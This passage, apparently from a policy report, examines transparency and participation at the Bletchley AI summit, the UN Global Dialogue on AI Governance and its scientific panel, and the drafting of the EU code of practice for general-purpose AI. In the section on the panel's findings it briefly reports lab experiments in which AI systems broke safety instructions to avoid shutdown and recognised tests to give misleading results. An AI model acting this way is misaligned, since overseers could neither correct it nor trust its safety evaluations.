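The next day the UK Government listed eight "more ambitious policies" that participants had discussed and would return to at later summits. The pause is not among them, and the nearest policy is a rule that developers must prove some models safe before release, which would create "gates" that models must pass. That could delay a product without restricting the research behind it. Outsiders who compare the two documents can see that the pause disappeared, but they can't tell why. Companies or governments may have objected to it, or the officials may have thought that the gates covered the same concern or left it out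 for reasons of their own.

The wording of the eight policies gives a few clues to how much support each had. "Multiple participants" thought that voluntary commitments would eventually have to become law, and "several attendees" raised interference in elections. For the gates, the wording is only "it was suggested". Officials could evidently indicate how much support an idea had without naming anyone, but they did so only for some ideas.

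One guest, the Dutch digital minister Alexandra van Huffelen, told Computer Weekly that the companies had admitted they did not know exactly what their products were doing. She said many people from governments, research institutes and non-governmental organisations had replied that the companies' safety policies were not good enough. She also said the companies wanted more time for testing before governments regulated them, yet wanted to release their products because only ordinary users could test them properly.

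According to the official summary of the roundtable on company policies, firms are making "significant progress", but their policies must improve within months and cannot replace regulation. Van Huffelen's account is compatible with this and also shows who was criticising whom. But it is one participant's version, from a minister who wanted faster regulation. She was also describing the whole day, so she and the officials may not have had the same exchange in mind.

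Even the chairs' reports leave some doubt about what participants concluded. In the summary of the scientists' roundtable, AI vendors bear the burden of proving their products safe, while scientists design the tests. In Computer Weekly's report of feedback from the chair, Angela McLean, the burden of proof falls on both suppliers and the scientific community, which would be a considerable difference in a safety law.

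The roundtables probably had no effect on the Bletchley Declaration, since the countries agreed to it on the same day. A fuller record would therefore have been most useful for later summits, where a government or charity might have wanted to revive the idea of a pause and find out who had opposed it.

### Unattributed remarks, livestreams and closed meetings

Many policy meetings take place under the Chatham House Rule. Participants may use what they hear, but may not reveal who said it or the speaker's organisation. Strictly applied, the rule also prevents them from identifying other participants, though a host can publish a guest list and keep only the remarks unattributed. The official summaries from Bletchley follow much the same principle. Van Huffelen also attributed her quotations to companies in general, without naming any.

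The rule lets an official test an idea without committing their government to it. It also lets a company argue against regulation in private after supporting it in public, and nobody outside the room can point out the contradiction.

Parliament learned little more than the press. A week after the summit, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Matt Clifford where agreement had been hardest to reach. Clifford declined, "for obvious reasons", to discuss the negotiations or individual contributions made in closed sessions. He did name three unresolved subjects, without saying which side any guest was on: open-source models, how broadly to define safety, and the gap between the few countries that make AI and the many that only use it. Dawn Butler, a member of the committee, asked for the presentations that the new AI Safety Institute had given at the roundtables, and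 offered to receive them in private. Emran Mian, the senior official beside Clifford, said he would get back to her.

Viewers of a livestream can hear who said what. At Bletchley the organisers kept the press out of the roundtables but livestreamed the chairs' feedback afterwards. Such material took some effort to find. The *Data Policy Digest* (2023), by the campaign group Connected by Data, links to all the events the group could find on film or in transcript. The French Foreign Ministry's page on the Paris summit has a link for watching it, and New Delhi's live streams had more than 900,000 views. But speakers on camera know that voters, customers and rival governments may be watching, and seldom concede anything. Hours of video may therefore reveal less than a page of candid minutes about why a government changed its position.

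The meetings between leaders and company executives have left the least detailed public record. The Bletchley programme described the second day in two sentences. The UK government later published summaries of three of that day's discussions, but not of the Prime Minister's session with the companies. Outsiders have the agreed statement on testing from that session and a short passage about it in the chair's overall summary.

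At Seoul, a select group of industry leaders was due to tell heads of government by video how they were keeping their Bletchley promises, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. In Paris, the public programme for 10 February was a large forum at the Grand Palais. On the same day, President Macron was to host European leaders and chief executives at his official residence. The European Commission announced that meeting in advance, so the public knew it was planned but not what the executives would ask for.

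### What needs to be confidential

Organisers of closed meetings have good reasons for secrecy. Some information could help an attacker, and some belongs to companies. People speak more frankly when nobody will quote them, and rival governments find it easier to compromise in private. But each reason applies to only some of the eight items.

Public bodies already separate sensitive material from the rest. When someone asked for the Scottish Government's *Correspondence relating to the UK Government's AI safety summit*, officials released most of it. They withheld some frank advice and exchanges of views, confidential communications, personal data and draft documents.

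The security argument for secrecy is strongest for test results. Suppose government testers find a prompt that makes a model explain how to spread a dangerous virus. If they published the prompt, an attacker could copy it. Even if they published only the result, an attacker would learn which model to try. Mian told MPs that the government wanted to work as openly as possible, but saw clear limits when testing capabilities that affect national security. He also said that people needed enough information to have confidence in the tests. A government can publish which risks it tests for and how it approaches them, as Britain's AI taskforce did in two progress reports, without revealing the dangerous details.

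AI companies have a fair claim to keep technical details and contract terms private, but a much weaker claim to secrecy about whether they kept a public promise. Clifford said that the agreements giving the government access to the leading companies' models were "hugely complex", with commercial, security and intellectual property concerns. The Bletchley testing agreement was not binding, and Clifford acknowledged that the parties could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Publicity is one of the few penalties for doing so, and it depends on outsiders being able to find out.

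Negotiating positions are harder to disclose. A minister who makes an offer in public can face attacks at home before getting anything in return, and so has a reason to stick to the opening demand. In private, the same minister can explore a trade and drop it if the other side refuses. Bletchley gives this argument weak support. The United States and China signed the same declaration there, but the text was general and bound nobody, so they might have signed it even if outsiders had seen every draft.

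Secrecy can also mislead the public in ways governments do not want. After Bletchley, for example, Clifford had to correct press reports about China's participation in the second day. A published list of participants for each session would have prevented at least some of the confusion without revealing anyone's negotiating position.

Governments also need less privacy once they have signed. They will meet again and may want to hide how far they were prepared to go, but a host could publish its first draft and the changes to it after the summit, without naming who asked for them. Outsiders could then see what the negotiators had removed. Publishing a draft while negotiators can still change it would give outsiders more influence, but it would also give lobbyists and hostile governments more time to attack a fragile compromise.

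Forums have reason to withhold speakers' names, and perhaps their exact words, so that people speak candidly in the discussion. The companies might not have admitted in front of reporters that they did not fully understand their products. But a summary could record that some participants proposed a pause and others opposed it, and give each side's main reason. If only two companies attended, even "a company objected" might identify the speaker, so the chair would sometimes have to be vaguer.

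Governments can publish their selection criteria without revealing dangerous knowledge or trade secrets. If officials have excluded someone on security grounds, they can publish the general rule and keep the intelligence private. Publishing criteria does make it easier for rejected organisations to dispute the decision, and a team with ten weeks to organise a summit might dread the extra correspondence, but a short deadline for appeals would avoid most of that work.

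Publishing names needs more care. Before a summit, a prime minister's movements are a security matter, but whether Liverpool John Moores University is sending someone can hardly be one. Afterwards, data protection is the main obstacle to naming individuals. The host could ask for consent when guests register, and leave out anyone who would be at risk, such as a dissident or an employee who criticises their own company. The British government evidently thought publication was possible, because in January 2024 it promised to release the names once it had followed the procedures.

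Submissions are even easier to publish if the host announces at the start that it will publish them and lets companies put sensitive material in a confidential annex. Some organisations might then write more cautiously, but readers could see which arguments officials had received and which of them the official summary left out. Nobody can make that comparison for the events before Bletchley.

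## The United Nations Dialogue, open to every country

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 members of the United Nations, so no host decides which governments may attend. Unlike the summits, it also has written rules. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, adopted them in August 2025 as resolution 79/325, which also set up a scientific panel on AI.

### The rules

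The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) describes the Dialogue as a platform "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders" to discuss international cooperation, share lessons and hold "open, transparent and inclusive discussions". The Dialogue meets each year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York.

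The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The first co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

Participants have no declaration to sign. The co-chairs don't negotiate their summary with governments, which reduces its political weight, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society. But this has the advantage that no country can hold up the text or insist on removing an awkward sentence. No country has to accept the text. The United States and the United Kingdom withheld their signatures in Paris, but a government that dislikes the co-chairs' summary can't do the same. In this respect, even a powerful state has less control over the result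 than it would at a summit.

The rules also exclude military AI, stating that the activities of the Dialogue and the panel "are limited to the non-military domain". A June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used "non-military" only to describe the Global Digital Compact, the earlier agreement on which the resolution builds. By 17 July another United Nations draft applied the limit to the Dialogue and the panel, and that wording stayed in the final text. Both drafts are on the UN's website, so outsiders can see that negotiators tightened the clause, but not which governments asked for the change.

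UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the first session by appealing for worldwide controls on AI and warning about "killer robots" on the battlefield, according to UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Battlefield weapons are outside the Dialogue's scope. It can still discuss a criminal who uses AI to make a weapon, or a civilian system that escapes control, so its scope includes most of what the summits call frontier risk.

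### Registration, submissions and themes

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. People from charities, universities and companies had to register by sending the United Nations a passport or identity card and a letter of nomination on headed paper, signed by the head of their organisation or department. The organisers reviewed every request, and nobody could attend as a private individual. A charity with three employees could qualify under these rules, but a warehouse worker fired by an algorithm would have needed an organisation to nominate her. Global Partners Digital rates the process "partly open", the middle grade on its scale.

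People who couldn't go to Geneva could send a written submission beforehand or watch the session on UN Web TV. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, helped to run the session. The organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 submissions, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first.

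Before the session, the United Nations described the themes as still taking shape through consultation. But the four it proposed are the four that went ahead, and between them they cover all seven subjects that the General Assembly had listed in 2025:

| Theme in Geneva | Subjects from the resolution |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects |
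| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, open data and open models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy systems; compatibility between governance approaches |
| Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

The submissions may have influenced the discussion under each heading, but there is no sign that they changed the headings. Frontier AI is not among the seven subjects, and the word "frontier" does not appear in the resolution. The Assembly's stated aims for the Dialogue were sustainable development and closing digital divides.

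Outsiders had a more direct chance to influence the thematic sessions. Each theme was to have two co-chairs, one from government and one from outside it. They would help shape the agenda, moderate the discussion and keep participation balanced, according to *UN begins organising thematic leadership for AI governance summit* by CADE, a project that helps civil society take part in digital diplomacy. This would give the outside co-chairs more control than most civil society groups had at the summits. The call asked for ministers or other high-level officials from governments and senior representatives from elsewhere, so a junior researcher or community organiser was unlikely to qualify.

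The final deadline for applications was 28 May, less than six weeks before the session, which left the thematic co-chairs little time to change anything. UN staff also kept part of the moderating role. The transcript of the safety session, in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, begins with a handover to facilitators from the UN's computing centre and its disaster risk office.

### Who came and who spoke

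Published attendance figures range from 2,200 to over 4,200. The day after the session, Tammsaar gave 2,200 participants from over 100 countries and 1,800 "entities", according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*. The co-chairs' summary, published later, puts attendance above 3,000. It lists 163 national delegations, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations from outside government, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the German political foundation FES, puts attendance at around 4,000, and *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts it at over 4,200. Both give more than 170 countries.

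Tammsaar may have been using an early count. The higher totals may include people who registered but didn't come, or visitors to the two other UN technology events in Geneva that week. The official website, the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, also gives 163 country delegations, so that is the best-supported number. It is about 84 per cent of the UN's members, far more than took part in any of the summits. About 30 member states did not take part, even though they needed no host's approval.

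None of these sources breaks down the participants into companies, universities and civil society, so readers can't tell whether industry outnumbered charities, as it did on the list for Seoul. The breakdown would be easy to produce, because every participant registered under a category.

According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first day had two hours for government statements in the main hall and one hour for a plenary with companies, researchers and civil society. The programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* lists another hour and a half for governments on the second day, followed by an hour and a half of mixed discussion. If all 163 delegations had shared the three and a half hours of government time equally, each would have had little more than a minute. Governments and other participants could also speak in the thematic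 sessions if they had signed up in advance.

The sessions on opportunities and on AI divides were scheduled for the same two hours, so a ministry that sent one official had to miss one of them, while a large delegation could attend both. This most disadvantaged the small states that universal membership is meant to help.

Outsiders can learn much more about what speakers said at the Dialogue than at Bletchley. The UN published recordings and transcripts, so a reader can find out what Germany's digital minister told the plenary without relying on an official's summary. Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts, and the UN warns that they are not official records. For one plenary, the recording is now 25 minutes shorter than the version used for the transcript.

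### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. It must publish a report each year and present it at the Dialogue. The report has to be useful to policymakers, but the panel may not recommend policies.

The Secretary-General had to publish selection criteria and invite applications from anyone, giving "due consideration" to government nominees. The criteria included expertise, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their judgement. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint, out of more than 2,600 candidates by ITU's count.

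The list of members in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) breaks down as follows by the UN's regional groups:

| UN regional group | Members of the panel |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including Australia, Canada, Israel, Türkiye and the United States) | 15 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 |
| Africa | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 |
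| Eastern Europe | 3 |

The Western group has about 30 of the UN's 193 member states but well over a third of the panel, while the 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean share four members. China, Germany and the United States each have two, the most the rules allow. The panel is still much broader than the summit core group that Velasco and colleagues proposed, which had no African or Latin American country. The list doesn't give the members' sex, so it can't show whether the Secretary-General achieved gender balance. One co-chair is a man from a developed country (the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio) and the other is a woman from a developing country (the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa).

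The UN stresses that the panel's members are independent of governments and companies, but not everyone is satisfied. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a background paper by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, includes in its reading list an article headed "The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence". One weakness is that the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the interests that candidates must disclose to the UN. Donors' contributions to the panel and the Dialogue, by contrast, must be public.

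### What the panel found on frontier risk

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue. The report covers seven fields, from agriculture to child safety, and discusses frontier risk at length. The members are especially worried about AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. They cite a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months.

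They then explain why people may not be able to control such systems. Nobody can yet guarantee scientifically that an agent will follow its instructions, and evidence of agents breaking them is growing. In laboratory experiments, some systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and can give misleading results, so a model could pass a safety test and still behave dangerously in use.

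The testing arrangements make this worse because companies largely design the tests for their own models, and government experts mostly receive the data that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that unless independent testers evaluate the models to a common standard, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". It also warns that AI could help people with little expertise carry out cyberattacks or misuse biotechnology, and that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

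Bengio put it more strongly in a United Nations (2026) press release, saying that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". He was describing a lack of evidence for safety, and did not give a probability of disaster. The report itself represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. The evidence about shutdowns comes from laboratories, where researchers often set up unusual situations, so it is better evidence of what systems can do than of how often they would do it.

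Delegations had only five days to read all this before they met. Still, the panel may be the best way for frontier risk to influence the Dialogue, because its report must be on the programme every year, whether or not governments ask for the subject. Brookings reported on a discussion whose rules barred naming speakers. Participants thought the panel had already widened the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to include safety and security.

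### How much time frontier risk received

The panel's report had one hour on the first day's programme. The safety session on the second day lasted just under three hours, but it also covered the compatibility of different countries' rules. Frontier risk can have filled only part of these roughly four hours, though speakers could also raise it in other sessions. At Bletchley, frontier AI was the main subject of both days.

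Part of the safety session covered AI safeguards in general. According to eTrade for all, panellists said that safeguards often lacked supporting evidence and human oversight, and that systems needed safeguards throughout their use as well as during training. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, called the lack of oversight capacity "one of the least-discussed AI divides". Her point connects the governments' priority with everyone else's, because a country that can't test a frontier model needs capacity-building before it can do much about safety.

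Frontier risk is hard to find in the result. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an abstract of the co-chairs' summary, lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI has great promise and wide implications, and countries need capacity as well as access
- gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills require investment and cooperation
- human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system
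- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone

Three of these correspond to themes in Geneva. The last covers the part of the safety theme about compatibility between different approaches, but the abstract does not mention loss of control, misuse or tests of frontier models. The first two points include capacity-building, which governments put first in the consultation, but no point is devoted to safety, which most other groups had put first.

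The co-chairs did not necessarily ignore the other groups. They were listing points of agreement, and participants may have discussed frontier risk at length without agreeing. But a summary of agreement among 163 delegations will tend to favour subjects nobody objects to, and investment in skills is easier to support than limits on the most advanced models.

### Complaints the day after

The MAP-AI project, which had paid for experts to travel to New Delhi, held a meeting in Geneva on 8 July for people from civil society, universities, industry and international bodies. It was part of a day of meetings with 180 attendees. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) gives the organisers' breakdown: 70 from civil society, 39 from standards bodies and foundations, 24 academics, 19 government representatives, 17 from industry and 11 from think tanks.

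Many complaints were about procedure. Participants didn't know how the organisers had chosen contributors or what had happened to the written submissions. Several civil society organisations said they had had no chance to engage, and participants found some consultations "more monologue than dialogue". Participants also thought that health and labour had received too little attention and that the discussion of human rights was weaker than the theme had led them to expect.

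They also objected to symbolic inclusion, in which a forum displays a wide range of participants but gives them no power. People from marginalised communities, and those whose data AI companies use, were largely absent. One proposed remedy was a citizens' track that would bring the views of local assemblies to the UN.

López accepted part of this criticism. She told the meeting that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers, and urged participants to help bring them in next time. Tammsaar acknowledged complaints that the Dialogue could not accommodate every member state, and mentioned efforts to fund delegates who couldn't afford to travel. The resolution encourages such support but leaves it to voluntary donations. In April the secretariat was still looking for money for the session itself, and ITU's *Global Dialogue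 on AI Governance at Palexpo, Geneva, Switzerland* (2026), a letter to governments, invited them to help with the cost.

The complaints came from people who want a larger role for civil society, and because speakers can't be named, it is impossible to tell how many held each view. The co-chairs' admissions make the complaint about missing groups more convincing. The complaint about submissions is also plausible. ITU published how each group ranked the topics, which is more than Britain did for the events before Bletchley, but a charity can't learn from a ranking what officials did with its proposal.

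A safety group at the same meeting proposed more specific ideas than the official points of convergence. Its members wanted governments to agree within a year on a short list of prohibited uses, and to make developers responsible for keeping their systems controllable. They considered AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, to be dominated by the West, and wanted to involve more countries in them. The group had no formal way to put these proposals into the co-chairs' summary.

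### The United States, China and the next session

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The United States did not force one, though it was willing to stand alone that day. At the same meeting it cast the only vote against a different text, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Letting a text pass does not mean supporting it, however, and in Geneva the American delegation kept a low profile. Other countries sent more than 60 ministers, while the United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. The EU's statement called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

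The United States and China were also building their own groups. In late June, at a Washington summit on technology supply chains, 34 countries joined the United States in a pro-growth statement on AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, with headquarters planned in Shanghai. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. A forum that includes every country can't do much about frontier models if those two governments prefer to act elsewhere.

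ITU announced that developing countries would take part "with full standing to shape outcomes — not as observers". They gained equal access and the right to ask for the floor, which they never had at Bletchley or Seoul. Some participants in the Brookings discussion considered the Dialogue the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to influence the direction of AI governance. Others found the debate abstract and the way forward unclear. On Velasco and colleagues' scale, many countries moved from being absent to contributing to the discussion. None reached the highest level, where governments negotiate and endorse a text, because the Geneva session had no such text.

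That may change at the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must consult governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue. The Dialogue's current mandate covers only this one further session.

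Every government will be able to argue over the wording of those understandings, including those that have never been to an AI summit. Companies and civil society can only send contributions, which the co-chairs must take into account. A charity that wants the UN to treat loss of control as a priority will therefore need a government to propose it and the others to accept it. If governments put capacity-building first again, frontier risk could be missing from the first AI text that the Dialogue's members negotiate.

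## Open drafting: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

When the European Union drew up a code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2024 and 2025, charities, companies and academics could comment on the wording directly, without needing a government to propose changes. The European Commission published three drafts, including the rules for the most serious risks, before the final version.

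### What the code does

The code sets out how companies can comply with part of the AI Act, an EU law that came into force on 1 August 2024. The Act requires companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the EU market ("providers") to document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model carries "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents.

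Models with systemic risk are roughly what this report calls frontier AI. The *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) from the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, refers to capabilities "matching or exceeding" those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

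Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act either way. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must find another way to do so. Article 56 of the Act, reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, allowed the Commission to impose common rules if the code was late or inadequate. A comment on a draft could therefore affect how a company tests its models, whereas the summit declarations are not binding.

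### Who could comment

The AI Office accepted applications to take part from 30 July to 25 August 2024. Companies needed existing or planned operations in the EU. Academics and other independent experts could live anywhere, but had to show relevant expertise. Civil society organisations had to be present in the EU, have a legitimate interest in the code and represent a group that the code would affect. A rights group based only in Kenya could not apply, though a professor living there could. Participants were unpaid, but they met online, so they needed no visas or flights.

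Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals applied to take part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024). Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, later reported that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations, while Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that more than 1,400 stakeholders helped develop the code. The figure of nearly 400 covers only organisations, and the 1,400 may include everyone who contributed at any stage.

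The breakdown of participants is less certain. EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, from a network of democracy organisations, puts civil society at 11 per cent and industry at nearly half, but gives no source. If these figures are right, industry outnumbered civil society by about four to one.

Participants could join any of four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it, and how companies should manage it internally. The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts to lead the groups as chairs and vice-chairs, and did not pay them. They had to declare their interests and have none that could affect their impartiality.

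The chairs and vice-chairs also wrote the text. MediaLaws objects that the working groups, with about 300 members each, did not help write it. On Velasco and colleagues' scale of involvement, the members contributed to the discussion but did not negotiate or endorse the result.

### Three public drafts and a private one

| Date | Step | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | AI Office opens a consultation | All interested parties; over 430 responded |
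| 30 September 2024 | First plenary meeting | Nearly 1,000 attendees |
| 23 October 2024 | First provider workshop | Model providers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | Public could read it; participants could comment until 28 November |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | Public could read it; participants could comment |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Public could read it; participants could comment until 30 March |
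| By 24 June 2025 | Revised draft | Model providers received it |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code | Public could read it |

Anyone could read the three drafts, but only people the European AI Office had admitted could comment on them. The AI Office warned in its form for the first draft, *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), that it would discard answers from anyone else. Participants could also answer polls in online meetings, submit questions in writing or apply for one of ten speaking slots per meeting.

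The Commission's files contain about 354 general feedback forms on the first draft, about 229 on the second and about 158 on the third, according to a researcher's correspondence with the Commission on AsktheEU, a website for document requests. The decline suggests that people gave up, though some may have switched forms. The files also contain separate forms from the working group on risk assessment, about 150 on the second draft and about 107 on the third.

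The public part of the process ended in March. Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 24 June in *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* that AI companies had received a new version. STM, a publishers' association, complained in *EU AI Act's Code of Practice and summary of training content* that the AI Office was dealing with providers individually to win their support and had not disclosed its copyright measures. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Nemitz had recently retired as a Commission director. If he and Oueslati are right, nearly everyone else missed the last chance to object to specific wording.

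### The dispute over provider access

Providers had private workshops with the chairs from the start. The AI Office explained that they were the code's "main addressees", and it promised all participants minutes of the meetings. The Act also treats providers differently from other groups. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite all providers to help draw up a code, while civil society and others "may support the process".

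In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation based on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. It reports that 15 American companies were on the list for the workshops, nearly half of the total. About 350 other organisations could join only the plenaries and working groups, where participants could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office usually considered the ten with the most votes. Sources said that the office sometimes avoided controversial questions and had not distributed the promised minutes.

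Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used "the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His account is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's own call for participants, which offered providers the workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation".

The arrangement is easier to defend than the denial. Providers would have to carry out the rules, and they knew things about their models that the chairs needed to know. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could count as a compromise, since the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society. But the office could still have given other groups workshops too. It held one for civil society only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a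 free expression group, said the organisers told participants there that only minor changes were still possible.

The complaint about the minutes is harder to judge. The correspondence on AsktheEU mentions five documents with workshop minutes, so some workshops did have minutes. But it doesn't show whether these were the provider workshops, or whether participants received the minutes in time to use them.

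Companies had the opposite complaint. At a private meeting in January 2025, Google told the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google was right about the numbers, since providers made up perhaps a tenth of the approved organisations. But an hour with the chairs gives more influence than a vote on a list of questions, and so does a private meeting with the Commission.

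Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft also argued that the code went beyond the Act. The objection is serious because the code was supposed to explain legal duties, not add to them. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* noted that civil society groups were instead pushing for stricter and more detailed obligations.

Providers could also refuse to sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without their signatures the code would be "a joke", so the drafters had to concede enough to get them. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more leverage, because it could give the code general validity without any signatures. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed, and Meta refused.

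The two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultants who helped the AI Office, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments, which could affect what the chairs noticed. One of the consulting firms, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such ties could be problematic but were not automatically a conflict of interest.

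### How two provisions changed

The first provision concerns illegal discrimination on a large scale. The second draft included it in a list of risks that providers had to identify and reduce, along with nuclear risks and loss of human oversight. A separate list contained additional risks for them to consider. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for the chairs to move discrimination to that list, and the chairs did so in the third draft. A provider would then have to examine discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

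The companies asked for a precise change and soon got it, so they may well have caused it. But the chairs could also have had a legal reason. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas even a much simpler hiring program can discriminate. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis, reports that the third draft was late because the chairs wanted it to reflect feedback and be legally robust. But the Act did not require the change, because its definition of systemic risk also mentions harm to fundamental rights. The companies may have persuaded the chairs with a legal argument in their papers, in which case both explanations are partly right.

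Civil society organisations then protested in an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to her with "great concern". According to Bertuzzi, the June draft broadened the risk categories to include fundamental rights and democratic processes. EPD welcomed the reference to democratic processes in the final code but found it too vague. This looks like a partial success for the critics, because a general reference to fundamental rights can cover discrimination but gives a company a less definite duty than a named entry on the mandatory list. It is impossible to separate the effects of the two letters.

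The second provision required that outside experts assess the most capable models. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that, after the third draft, some industry bodies called external risk assessments "burdensome". The June draft kept the requirement but set conditions under which a company could use its own teams instead. Industry objections may have led to this exception, but the chairs could equally have added it to make the rule workable, for instance where no qualified evaluator was available.

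### Whose comments made a difference

Nobody seems to have published a full study of whose comments changed the code. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, concludes that industry participation shaped the code "to a significant extent", but it adds little independent evidence because one of its sources is Nemitz and Oueslati's opinion piece.

Scholars have studied public comments on American regulations for much longer, and they still disagree about how much the comments influence the final rules. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. Some studies found that businesses had disproportionate influence, while others that used computers to analyse large numbers of comments found at best weak links between what commenters requested and what the final rules contained. In one study of 854 rules, about two-thirds of the agencies'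 references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a comment at length to defend its decision in court.

Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 comments on 40 American government consultations related to AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, and universities, governments and civil society supplied more research and legal sources. If companies did have more influence on the European code, better evidence may not be the reason. The comparison is only suggestive, because the study did not measure influence and the American comments went to different officials under different rules.

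Mateus Carvalho, the researcher whose correspondence is on AsktheEU, is studying which civil society groups took part in the European process and what they contributed. In December 2025 he asked for participant lists, survey results and submissions. Two months later the Commission proposed that he limit his request to 15 documents. He objected that this was too few for meaningful research and asked for several hundred feedback forms. The Commission later sent three batches of files. A researcher could compare the forms with the drafts to see which requested changes appeared in the next version, but could not learn from them what companies had said in private meetings.

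### What published drafts add, and what they cost

Readers of the drafts could see that discrimination had moved to the optional list, and critics could object four months before the final version. After Bletchley, outsiders could see only that a proposed pause in AI development was in one official summary and missing from another. A guest at a summit may hear a minister praise human rights without learning that someone has removed them from the text. But the drafts didn't identify who had asked for a change, and the public knows about Google's and Microsoft's request only because campaigners obtained their papers.

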